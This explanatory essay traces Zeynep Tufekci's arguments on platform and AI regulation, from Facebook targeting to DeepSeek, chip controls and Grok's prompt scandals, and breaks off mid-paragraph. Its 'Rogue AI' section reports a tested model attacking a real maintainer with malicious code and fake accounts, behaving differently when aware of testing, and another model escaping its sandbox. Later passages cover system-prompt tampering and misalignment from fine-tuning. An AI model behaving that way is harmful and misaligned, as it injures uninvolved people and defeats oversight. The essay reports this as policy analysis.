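# Zeynep Tufekci on AI regulation and public oversight

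## What Tufekci concluded from social media, 2012 to 2022

Zeynep Tufekci is a Turkish-American sociologist who studies how technology changes politics and public life. She worked as a computer programmer before earning a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. She taught at the University of North Carolina and at Columbia, and is now a professor of sociology and public affairs at Princeton. Her book *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) is about protest movements that organise online. She also writes a column for The New York Times, and was a Pulitzer finalist in 2022 for columns on the pandemic and American culture.

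More recently she has turned to artificial intelligence. She argues that governments are preparing for the wrong dangers and trust the companies too much. She formed much of that view while watching Facebook, before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022.

Twelve terms recur in the debate over her positions:

- A large language model is a statistical model, trained on huge amounts of text, that generates language; ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, run on such models.
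- Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training; whoever has the file can copy, run and modify the model.
- An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.
- A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before any user's message.
- A deployer is the company or public body that puts an AI system into use, whether or not it built the system.
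- Self-regulation means rules that companies set and enforce for themselves, without legal compulsion.
- Containment is the policy of slowing the spread of powerful AI by restricting chips, weights or know-how.
- Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods abroad, here advanced AI chips.
- AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is loosely AI that matches people across most mental tasks.
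- Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence is Tufekci's own name for AI that is cheap, fast and useful enough to disrupt society without reaching AGI.
- A deepfake is AI-made video, audio or imagery that shows a real person saying or doing what they did not.
- Provenance is a checkable record of where a piece of media came from and how it has changed.

### The 2012 warning about campaign data

In November 2012, shortly after Barack Obama won re-election, the Times published Tufekci's column "Beware the Smart Campaign". Obama's team had hired an unprecedented number of data analysts and social scientists. They borrowed techniques from commercial marketing and tested messages in randomized field experiments, comparing voters who got a message with a similar group who did not. They also used a "persuasion score", roughly an estimate of how open a voter was to changing sides. In *My NYT Op-Ed*, a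 post introducing the column on CITP Blog, a Princeton technology-policy blog, Tufekci wrote that outsiders could not find out which data campaigns held on voters, how they used it, or what rights voters had over records that might cover their browsing, shopping and social media.

Tufekci worried about who could see a campaign's message. A television advertisement reaches everyone watching, including opponents and reporters, and the sponsor has to identify itself. On Facebook, a campaign could buy what The World (2016) describes as "dark posts", which appear only to chosen audiences and can be worded differently for each. A false claim spread this way may never be rebutted, because the people who could rebut it do not know it exists.

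In her 2018 MIT Technology Review essay, *How social media took us from Tahrir Square to Donald Trump*, Tufekci wrote that she had earlier understated her fears to avoid sounding like a curmudgeon. She had proposed only transparency and accountability for political ads and content on social media, modeled on the systems for television and radio.

Even that was poorly received. Ethan Roeder, the Obama campaign's data director, responded in an article headlined "I Am Not Big Brother" and called such worries "malarkey". In a long FRONTLINE interview from May 2018, titled *Zeynep Tufekci*, she recalled three kinds of reply from senior people on the campaign's data and social media teams. Some told her she was out of her mind. Others agreed that the tools were horrible but said that politics was a race and the other side would use them too. The rest thought the tools would always favour Democrats,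 because Republicans rejected science and so could never hire data scientists. She thought Republicans would not need to hire any, since Facebook would do the work for whoever paid. She told the story again in her 2025 keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

The people in the 2018 account worked for the campaign. Tufekci criticizes the Obama administration itself for doing little, saying it was slow to act on ad transparency and let Facebook buy Instagram and WhatsApp. When she urged her contacts at technology companies to hire far more people who knew the languages and politics of the countries the companies served, some said they agreed but did not run the company. Others asked whether she really wanted Facebook to act as a "minister of truth".

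In 2016 the Trump campaign, which had few data specialists of its own, did roughly what she had predicted. Facebook placed employees inside the campaign to help it use the platform, and the campaign tested messages on hundreds of thousands of people. The World reported that Trump's team told Bloomberg it had used dark posts to discourage particular groups from voting. She was right that the other side could buy the expertise, but it is harder to say whether the ads affected many votes.

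### Apologies and the business model

In March 2018 the public learned that an app had collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never installed it, and that its developer had passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, apologised. Tufekci (2018), in *Why Zuckerberg’s 14-Year Apology Tour Hasn’t Fixed Facebook*, an essay for Wired, described this as the latest of many apologies. In 2003 he had apologised for Facemash, a site that took Harvard students' pictures without consent and asked users to rate their looks. He apologised in 2006 for launching the News Feed without privacy controls, and in 2007 for Beacon, an advertising system that made people's purchases public. In 2010, after Facebook exposed information that users had not agreed to publish, he promised simpler controls within weeks,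 and in 2018 the company announced that it would make its privacy tools easier to find.

Tufekci's case rests on Facebook's business model, not on bad faith. Facebook sells advertisers access to particular people, and the more it knows about each person, the better it can target them. Its targeting software uses machine learning, meaning that it finds patterns in data instead of following steps a programmer wrote, and it needs a great deal of data. Collecting less would therefore probably reduce Facebook's revenue. Pressure from users, competitors and shareholders does not correct this. Users who leave lose touch with everyone who stays, Facebook buys or copies its serious rivals, and Zuckerberg controls the votes that shareholders would need to overrule him. The remaining pressure is embarrassment, which Facebook can handle with an apology. In 2018 Facebook offered to keep user data inside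 the company. Tufekci saw this as no sacrifice, because Facebook's business was already to sell access based on data that only it held.

A better chief executive would therefore not solve the problem. She told FRONTLINE that Zuckerberg had held back from some surveillance and targeting the company could have done, and that a Facebook run entirely by Wall Street might be much worse.

She also did not reject self-regulation outright. In the same interview, she wanted society to set rules for what the platforms may do, alongside industry standards and metrics. In the Wired essay, she asked Facebook for an ombudsman with real power inside the company, more staff to keep the platform healthy, and secure data access for independent researchers. She asked governments for rules on data retention and on hidden, surveillance-based targeting, strict enough to make those practices illegal or less profitable.

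One case in her own essay complicates this, because legal compulsion failed too. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, charged Facebook with repeatedly breaking its privacy promises and made it sign a consent decree (a binding settlement). Apps nevertheless went on harvesting the data of users' friends until about 2015. The record counts against weak enforcement at least as much as against voluntary promises. Apart from researcher access, she wrote little in her 2018 essays about how a regulator would catch violations in a system that outsiders cannot see.

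### Four rules for personal data

In April 2018, shortly before Zuckerberg testified before Congress, the Times published Tufekci's column "We Already Know How to Protect Ourselves From Facebook". She argued that legislators knew enough to act without having him explain his company to them, and she proposed four rules.

1. A company could collect personal data only from people who had opted in, after a clear and short request, and the same would hold for targeting individuals with messages. Silence would mean no. Under the existing system, she said in Democracy Now!'s *Facebook Doesn’t Sell Your Data. It Sells You*, no single click turned collection off, and she got lost in the menus herself despite her technical background.
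2. People could see everything a company held on them, including what it had inferred. Software can predict from likes, posting frequency and tone whether someone is about to enter a depressive or manic phase, before any symptoms. Her example was an advertiser of Las Vegas trips who tells the software only to find likely buyers, and so ends up targeting people on the edge of mania without knowing it.
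3. A company could use data only for purposes it had listed, and only for a set period, after which the data would expire. It could not keep ten years of someone's browsing in case a use turned up.
4. Government would regulate the use of data in aggregate. One person handing over a health record may lose nothing by it, while a company that holds such records on a billion people can do things that none of them foresaw when they agreed. Removing names is a poor safeguard: Tufekci (2019), in *Affidavit of Zeynep Tufekci*, an expert statement on a planned "smart" district in Toronto, warned that others can re-identify "anonymized" data.

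The first three are close to European law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect that May, requires consent, gives people free access to their data and makes companies delete data they no longer need, with fines of up to 4 percent of annual revenue, according to Fortune (2018). The United States had avoided such laws. Tufekci did not expect the European rules to change much, partly because nobody outside Facebook could see what it was doing to two billion people screen by screen. Her limit on aggregate use goes further than consent and access. It is also the hardest of the four to turn into law, because someone would have to decide at what size or for which uses a database becomes a public danger.

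An economics blog attacked the plan within days. Marginal Revolution's *Zeynep Tufekci’s Facebook solution* (2018) argued that listing every permitted use would produce more bureaucracy and less transparency, because demands of this kind had created the long consent statements that no one reads. This seems right as an objection to opt-in, and Tufekci partly grants it. That August she wrote in MIT Technology Review that clicking to agree to vague terms is not informed consent, and that ubiquitous digital surveillance "should simply end in its current form". She was calling for a prohibition, which better consent notices would not satisfy.

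She also thought the business could survive. Advertisers could match ads to content instead of tracking people across the web, for example by advertising scuba gear on a divers' forum, or users could pay. In a 2018 NPR interview, *Can Social Media Have A Structure That Does More Good Than Harm?* (Boise State Public Radio), she estimated that running Facebook had cost about 20 cents a month per American user a few years earlier. She also favoured breaking up the giant companies, but warned that this alone might leave five ruthless Facebooks with the same incentives.

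### Whether the harms were as large as she thought

The most serious objection to her argument is that data-driven campaigning may not work very well. Readers raised it as soon as she posted about the 2012 column. Benjamin Mako Hill commented on the CITP Blog that negative ads and photo opportunities manipulate people too, and that he was not convinced the data-driven methods were much more effective. Jeff Tignor, who had spent a month knocking on doors for Obama in 2008, thought conversations in person still mattered most.

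Later evidence gave the sceptics some support. In 2023 Andrew Guess and colleagues published an experiment in *Science*, run with the cooperation of Facebook's parent company, that gave consenting users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one for three months around the 2020 American election. The users spent less time on the platform, but their polarization and political knowledge did not measurably change. However, an experiment on individuals cannot show what happens to a country when everyone's feed works the same way, and the United States was less vulnerable than Myanmar, Tufekci's worst example. She warned in 2013 of ethnic cleansing there fuelled by social media, and Facebook had far too few Burmese speakers to catch the hate speech against the Rohingya minority.

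Her answer to the objection is better than her critics tend to allow. She called Cambridge Analytica "a bunch of hucksters" and doubted that it had done what it claimed. In her MIT Technology Review essay, she played down the echo chamber, because people probably meet more varied opinions online than offline, though they meet them surrounded by their own side, as football fans hear the opposing fans. She wrote that digital connectivity was the spark and "the kindling was already everywhere," and she blamed much of the political damage on other things, including the Iraq war, the 2008 financial crash and stagnant wages.

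This is a substantial concession about causes. It does not weaken her case for disclosure, because the public has reason to want to see political advertising whether or not it works. The case for banning whole kinds of data collection depends more on the size of the harm, although privacy is a separate reason for a ban.

### Who answers for an algorithm's decision

Tufekci had already extended the argument beyond advertising in a 2016 TED talk, *Machine intelligence makes human morals more important*, transcribed on Amara. She argued that engineers can check a bridge or an aeroplane against physical results, but there is no such benchmark for deciding whom to hire or predicting which convict will reoffend. Institutions were nevertheless handing these questions to machine-learning systems whose reasoning nobody could understand.

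A company might train a hiring system on its past employees and tell it to find people like the best of them. The system might learn to screen out applicants who are likely to become depressed, or women likely to become pregnant within a year or two. The program would have no variable labeled for depression or pregnancy, and the gender balance of the hires could look normal. When Tufekci asked a senior personnel manager at a conference what safeguards she had against this, the manager said she did not want to hear another word about it and walked away.

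Her second case was sentencing. A Wisconsin defendant, given six years for evading the police, wanted to know how a commercial program had calculated his risk score, but the company refused to let anyone challenge the algorithm in open court. The investigative newsroom ProPublica audited the program and found it barely better than chance. It also wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white ones. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both findings can be true at once, which helps Tufekci's argument because somebody still had to decide which kind of fairness a court owes a defendant.

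Tufekci concluded that an institution cannot "outsource" its responsibilities to machines. In AI policy terms, the deployer remains answerable for a decision even when another company built the system and neither can explain the result. She called for audits, "meaningful transparency" and suspicion of algorithms, but added that audits have limits. During the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, over a police killing, her Facebook feed showed her friends' charity ice-bucket videos and hid their posts about the protests. An auditor could document this but would have no correct ranking to compare it with.

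The talk goes no further than moral responsibility. Tufekci did not spell out a right to contest a score or legal liability for the employer or court that relies on one, though a reader might infer either. She also did not say who should conduct the audits.

### How far Facebook resembles later AI

By her 2017 TED talk on advertising, Tufekci was already calling the targeting systems artificial intelligence, and she feared what powerful people would do with them more than she feared machines running amok. Several features of the Facebook case carry over to chatbots. A private conversation with a chatbot is even harder for outsiders to inspect than a dark post, and a few companies again apply one set of rules to countries their staff barely know. The law has also fallen behind the technology again. She told FRONTLINE that American privacy law covered some health and financial data but barely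 addressed prediction, for the same reason that nobody had outlawed mind-reading. The reply she heard in 2012, that the tools are bad but the other side will use them, has become a standard argument against slowing AI down.

Tufekci's account of why advertising corrupts a platform applies less well to chatbots, because chatbot companies sold subscriptions from early on, which is close to what she recommended for Facebook. Users can also leave more easily, since they do not lose their friends by changing chatbots. But the company has more direct control over what users read. Facebook mostly ranked what other people had written, while a chatbot composes the text itself, under a system prompt that its owner can rewrite overnight, as xAI showed with Grok in 2025.

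Her data rules also fit AI awkwardly. Deleting a record after its expiry date does not remove what a model has already learned from it. A law aimed at Facebook had to bind only one company, which controlled its own servers, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it regardless of what the developer later agrees to do.

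## From ChatGPT to DeepSeek, 2022 to early 2025: the case against containing AI

Tufekci published her first column about chatbots, *What Would Plato Say About ChatGPT?* (2022), on 15 December, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Plato had feared that writing would give people "the show of wisdom without the reality", and she thought the phrase suited ChatGPT, which answered many of her questions well but sometimes produced plausible nonsense on the harder ones. Most of the column was about homework. She did not want schools to ban ChatGPT. Students could use it for research, then check the results and write their essays in class with a teacher present. This would require more teachers, so poorer schools might fall further behind. She also warned that cheating-detection software would falsely accuse some students.

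Tufekci ended the column with a broader request for policies that would let people live with dignity even if technology had made their skills obsolete, but she did not specify any. In the same passage, excerpted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2022), she recalled that societies had eventually responded to mechanisation with a safety net, a shorter working week and a minimum wage.

About a year later she spoke to the political scientist Ian Bremmer at the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation. Bremmer's company, GZERO Media (2023), released the conversation on 23 December 2023. They must have spoken after 30 October, because Tufekci mentions the American executive order on AI that Joe Biden signed that day.

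In the transcript *Talking AI*, Bremmer asks Tufekci what worries her about the AI debate. She says that people talk too much about whether AI will become smarter than humans, and too little about what corporations and governments will do once it makes things cheap. In her example, an employer who wanted to weed out future union organisers might once have had to spend $10,000 investigating each applicant, so employers did not bother. With software that is right 80 percent of the time and costs 10 cents per applicant, an employer could screen 100,000 people for the price of one such investigation.

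Most of the errors would affect people the employer was not trying to identify. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 applicants are likely organisers and that the software judges 80 percent of each group correctly. It would flag 16 organisers and 196 other people, though an employer with plenty of applicants might not care.

She also wanted governments to ban databases of faces and facial recognition on phones, much as they keep heavy metals out of food. She thought the technology was bound to spread, because the science was old and simple and only the data had been missing. Nobody could guard it as governments guard enriched uranium, but governments could still forbid its use. She was hopeful about regulation in general, saying that the American executive order and similar efforts elsewhere had "pluses" and that governments seemed ready to revise their rules as they learned.

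### The argument of the DeepSeek column

By February 2025 she was much less patient. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones despite American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In *The dangerous AI nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for*, which The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reprinted on 6 February, Tufekci wrote that it hardly mattered how DeepSeek had done it or whether it had cheated, as commentators were asking. She thought the lesson was that the American approach to AI safety had been "largely nonsense", because nobody could ever have contained the technology.

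Tufekci compares AI with nuclear weapons. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by restricting enriched uranium, watching certain scientists and inspecting laboratories. This worked because only a few specialists could develop a bomb and every bomb needs its own fissile material. But the core idea behind today's AI dates from the 1940s, and people all over the world know how to apply it. Developing a new model is expensive, but the result is only a file of model weights, which costs almost nothing to copy. Containment therefore fails as soon as one capable model gets out, whether its developer releases it or someone steals it. Even if DeepSeek had hoarded forbidden chips or taken work from OpenAI, she argued, it and others could keep doing the same.

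This argument is convincing about weights but less so about chips. Tufekci says that vast data sets and powerful graphics processors opened the floodgates for AI. Unlike weights, processors can't be copied digitally. A few companies make the advanced ones and have to manufacture each one separately, so in this respect chips are much like uranium. The column treats keeping weights secret and restricting chips as parts of one failed policy, but a government could give up on secrecy and still get something from restricting chips.

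She also argued that containment served the companies. The industry had sold "out-of-touch leaders" a fiction, she wrote, to get the government to restrain its competitors. OpenAI warned that AI might threaten humanity, kept its model weights private and stood to profit from government protection. This extends her complaint about Facebook, that officials mistake a company's interests for the public's.

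There is some support for this. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the defence contractor Palantir and the data company Scale AI cited competition from China when they lobbied for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large military contracts. But they wanted spending, not limits on chips, and those limits cost other American companies money. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) warned that the limits could shrink chipmakers' sales abroad. The industry was divided, and the column offers no evidence that AI companies were behind the chip rules.

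She spends only a few lines on what governments should do. She wants them to harden networked infrastructure against attack "instead of just regulating exports", which leaves some room for export controls even though she calls containment futile. She also wants them to consider how corporations and governments could use existing AI to entrench their power, erode rights and worsen inequality. She coined the term Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence in this column to argue that such AI had already arrived. Otherwise she poses questions, such as which rights are under threat and which institutions will need rebuilding. She does not call for a ban on facial recognition in the column, though a reader who knows the GZERO interview might infer one.

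### What Biden actually signed

Tufekci writes that Biden signed one executive order restricting the sale of chips to China and then another setting safety and security mandates. The second is the order of October 2023, which Donald Trump revoked on his first day back in office. She is mistaken about the first, because the Commerce Department imposed the chip restrictions through its own export rules in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. It acted under the Export Control Reform Act, which, as Cremean (2026) explains, covers technologies with both commercial and military uses. Biden did sign an order on China and chips in August 2023, but it restricted American investment in Chinese companies, not chip sales.

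The slip does not affect her argument, but she also omits an interim rule that might. The Biden administration issued it just before leaving office, and it applied well beyond China. From the New World's *The Case for Undoing Biden's AI Diffusion*, a hostile account, says companies would need a licence to export advanced chips and the leading closed models to most of the world, including Portugal, Switzerland and Israel. This rule would have been a better target for her, because restricting the models themselves is much closer to the nuclear-style containment she was attacking than restricting chips is.

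### A model on a USB stick

To show how easily AI spreads, Tufekci writes that some models fit on a USB stick and that people can replicate them by plugging the stick into new laptops. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 671 gigabytes and fit on a one-terabyte stick. Copying them at 100 megabytes a second takes a little under two hours.

Running it is harder. The computer has to keep the weights in fast memory while it works, and an ordinary laptop has perhaps 16 or 32 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the period, has 80, so storing the 671 gigabytes of weights takes nine of these chips, not counting the memory for users' conversations. A small company can afford that. But if, for illustration, nine chips can serve a thousand people at once, serving a million takes 9,000 chips.

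DeepSeek also released smaller versions that run on good consumer laptops, as Lawfare noted at the time. The USB example is literally true of those versions, though they are weaker. Giving someone a model on a USB stick lets them use it, but doesn't enable them to offer it to a whole country.

Training also takes many chips, more than the low cost quoted for DeepSeek suggests. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen traced that figure to the 2,788,000 hours of chip time DeepSeek reported for V3, the model underlying R1, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. This covers only the final successful run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. Allen granted "some merit" to parts of the claim that controls had failed to restrain China, but said it was wrong to conclude that developing and serving such models no longer takes huge numbers of advanced chips.

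### Amodei's case for chip controls

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published the opposing case days before Tufekci's column in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which argued that R1 made the controls more important. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with DeepSeek's, so he had a commercial interest in rules that hold Chinese companies back. He said he was leaving aside whether DeepSeek threatened American AI companies.

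He first argued that DeepSeek's low costs were normal. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek had trained V3 roughly a year after the American models it resembled, and he thought the gap in quality was equivalent to about a twofold difference in training cost. Together, the two factors meant that a training cost one-eighth as large would be on trend. He argued that companies respond to such savings by spending the same amount or more on a better model, not by buying fewer chips.

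Amodei wrote that DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. Some were models that the United States still allowed, others had probably shipped before the 2023 rules banned them, and some had probably been smuggled. He argued that a company could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips. If the United States and its allies were the only ones with those chips, he wrote, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI would help build better AI.

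People with no company to protect made some of the same arguments. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, pointed out that effective chip restrictions had begun only in October 2023, so it was too early to call them a failure. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejected the idea that controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to be efficient, since American companies were constantly becoming more efficient too. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, added that the controls were meant to limit China's total computing power more than to stop any single project.

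That last distinction explains much of the disagreement. Tufekci asks whether controls can keep capable AI out of other people's hands, and one good Chinese model is enough to show that they cannot. R1 provides little evidence on Amodei's question, which is how many such systems China will be able to build and run.

### What the 2026 evidence shows about models and chips

Open-weight models have stayed close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each important open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

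Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap at about four months in May 2026. In October it found a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability, as reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measured a lag of four to seven months on its own hacking tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open-weight models are, because developers can tune models to those benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones.

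By any of these measures, Tufekci was right that restrictions would not keep powerful models from spreading. The figures also show that several companies can still build good reasoning models, nearly two years after Amodei thought that period would soon end. Raschka counts only public models, so Amodei's forecast of a lasting lead could still come true if companies keep much stronger models to themselves.

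Two articles, however, attribute Huawei's lag in AI chips to export controls. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centres in China. They estimated its power supply from its cooling equipment, then used that and Huawei's chip sales to estimate the number of chips. They put the site's computing power at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) put Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

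So the controls seem to have limited how much AI China can run, but not to have kept its models far behind in quality. It is hard to say how large either gap would be without the controls, and the policy has changed. In December 2025 Trump agreed to license sales of some advanced chips to China, a decision Brookings (2026) defended. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself before 2028 or 2029.

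Tufekci's own argument gives her a reason to care about export controls on chips. She told Bremmer that what matters is AI at the scale of a billion people, and AI at that scale runs on large numbers of chips. A hacker needs only one copy of a model, while a government that wants to read everyone's messages also needs the chips to process them. But export controls do nothing to stop an American employer from using AI to screen out union organisers, which worried her at least as much.

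### Hardening the networks

Her call to harden networks has held up better than anything else in the column. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read this as an admission that governments could no longer reserve AI's hacking abilities for well-meaning users, and he agreed.

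The debate in his title concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. This is the hardening Tufekci asked for, but it depended on containment, because the defenders could get ahead only while attackers lacked the same model. With a lag of six or seven months, a head start that begins in April ends in October or November, which is useful if the defenders hurry. In her column, Tufekci sets preparation against containment and does not consider using containment to gain time for preparation.

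They may not be able to hurry enough. Programmers often publish a security fix in a program's source code before users receive the update, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in October 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. People called that month "Black October" because there were so many critical disclosures. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought the strain on emergency teams looked like "the system working", but expected the surge to last a long time. Tufekci did not say who should pay for these repairs, or whether the law should force companies to make them.

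### Rogue AI

In her column, Tufekci tells readers to stop "fantasizing about how some future rogue AI could attack us". She had been more careful in the GZERO interview, where she said only that cheap tools in the hands of the powerful were a much more likely danger than Arnold Schwarzenegger arriving from the future.

The UK AI Security Institute's report of October 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, makes the word "fantasizing" hard to defend. In July the institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In replays of the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no connection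 to the test, even though its answers to separate questions often described attacking as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also more often mentioned that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, describes a second case in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). It says that in July 2026 a model found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network.

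Both models were being tested, and nothing in these accounts suggests a long-term plan to seize power like those in the films she was mocking. Her ranking of the dangers may still be correct, because people have already used AI to do far more damage than AI has done on its own. But models can now attack real targets that nobody chose for them, and a government that followed her column would have had little reason to look for this. The remedies also overlap more than she acknowledged, since a well-defended network keeps out a runaway model as well as a human hacker.

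### The 2026 access framework

Finding such behaviour before a model goes on sale requires early access to it. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would let the American government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not require a licence.

That month the Commerce Department also sent a private letter to Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for tighter export controls on chips. Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, that the letter used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to a model, apparently including foreigners inside the United States. He said the Trump administration had introduced these restrictions even though it was not enforcing the controls on models it had inherited from Biden. Anthropic withdrew its two most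 advanced models and restored them on 1 July.

OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026, the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* concluded that the arrangement amounted to licensing in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement.

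The framework solves part of the problem Tufekci had identified at Facebook, where nobody outside the company could see what it was doing. Officials can now see, but the public still doesn't know what those officials test for, what would make them hold a model back, or whether they treat every company alike. The secrecy also prevents the public from checking her suspicion that companies shape such rules to hurt their competitors. One could infer from her work on Facebook that she would demand published criteria and access for independent researchers, neither of which needs to reveal how to misuse a model.

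The framework also has the limit Tufekci pointed out in 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that U.S. export controls cannot stop the spread of advanced AI. Washington can delay an American company's release by 30 days, but a Chinese developer can publish its weights without its permission. According to Raschka's figures, that developer's best model is about three months behind.

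## Grok and the limits of company control, May to July 2025

In May 2025, three months after the DeepSeek column, Tufekci turned to the danger of a company changing its own chatbot, which involves no foreign rival or leaked weights.

Users of X, Musk's social network, can tag Grok in a post to get a public reply. For several hours on 14 May, many of those replies brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever the question. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes a user who asked about a baseball pitcher's pay and got an answer about violence against white farmers, with no mention of baseball. Musk had been promoting the genocide claim, though there is no evidence that South Africa has organised such killings.

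When Tufekci asked Grok for an explanation, it gave what it called the verbatim text of an instruction in its system prompt. She posted a screenshot, and Defector's *Elon Musk's Idiot Chatbot Goes Full Boer* reproduces the wording. The text directed Grok to accept the genocide narrative as real and reflect it in its answers "even if the query is unrelated".

This fitted the behaviour very well, but a language model can produce a fitting explanation whether or not it is copying a real instruction. Tufekci gave that warning in her Times column on the episode, "For One Hilarious, Terrifying Day, Elon Musk's Chatbot Lost Its Mind" (17 May 2025). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* also cautioned against trusting the text. Identical wording from several separate conversations would have been better evidence, but only xAI could confirm whether the instruction was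 real.

Late on 15 May, xAI gave a partial explanation. It said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt early on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person, and its statement did not include the wording of the change.

Tufekci feared that one hidden change to a chatbot could alter what millions of people believe. She also feared that outsiders could not verify the cause, since they have to rely on the company or on a chatbot that makes things up. The prospect of a hidden change is more worrying than the episode itself, which people noticed because the change was so clumsy. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, the responses might have passed for ordinary answers. Platformer expected later interventions to be subtler.

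### MechaHitler

On 8 July a fake account under the name Cindy Steinberg tried to cause outrage by cheering the deaths of children in floods in Texas. Grok's replies linked the surname to Jewish radicals, and when a user asked who could best deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a video-game villain. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

In *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown*, published on 11 July, Tufekci blames Musk for much of Grok's behaviour. He had asked his followers for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, and they sent conspiracy theories. xAI then told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. But she argues that every company has the same underlying problem, because large language models "can only be nudged, not controlled or directed".

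A system prompt is text that the model processes along with the user's message and any earlier posts in the thread. Unlike the instructions in a conventional program, which a computer carries out exactly, it makes some continuations more likely and others less likely. The result also depends on the rest of the conversation and what the model learned in training, so the same instruction can work well in one conversation and badly in another.

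Tufekci compares Grok with two earlier chatbots. Microsoft released Tay in 2016 and shut it down after it quickly began posting racist and antisemitic messages, largely because users had set out to corrupt it. In 2024, Gemini generated pictures of Black Nazis and female popes after Google instructed it not to make its pictures of people excessively white and male. Google stopped generating images of people for a while. Gemini is the better comparison for her purpose because its failure came from the company's own instruction, which had a reasonable aim but went too far.

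Musk soon gave her argument some support. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reports that he wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

However, Willison, an independent AI researcher with a widely read blog, quoted the programmer Ian Bicking, who pointed out that a small prompt change could not push other companies' models into Nazism. If so, xAI trained Grok carelessly, and a more careful company can have more control than "nudged" suggests. Companies also have tools besides prompts, including further training and filters that block a reply before anyone sees it.

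In her May column, Tufekci worried that a company could change a chatbot's politics overnight, but in July she worried that companies could not control their chatbots. Both can be true, since pushing a model's answers in some direction is much easier than getting the exact answers one wants. But the remedies differ. The fear of deliberate manipulation is a reason to find out who changed the prompt, while the fear of accidents is a reason to test changes before they go live.

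### The fine-tuning study

To show that the problem goes beyond Grok, Tufekci cites an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o began praising Hitler after a little extra training. Jan Betley and colleagues first circulated the work in early 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned the model, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 coding tasks answered with code that contained security flaws and no warning about them.

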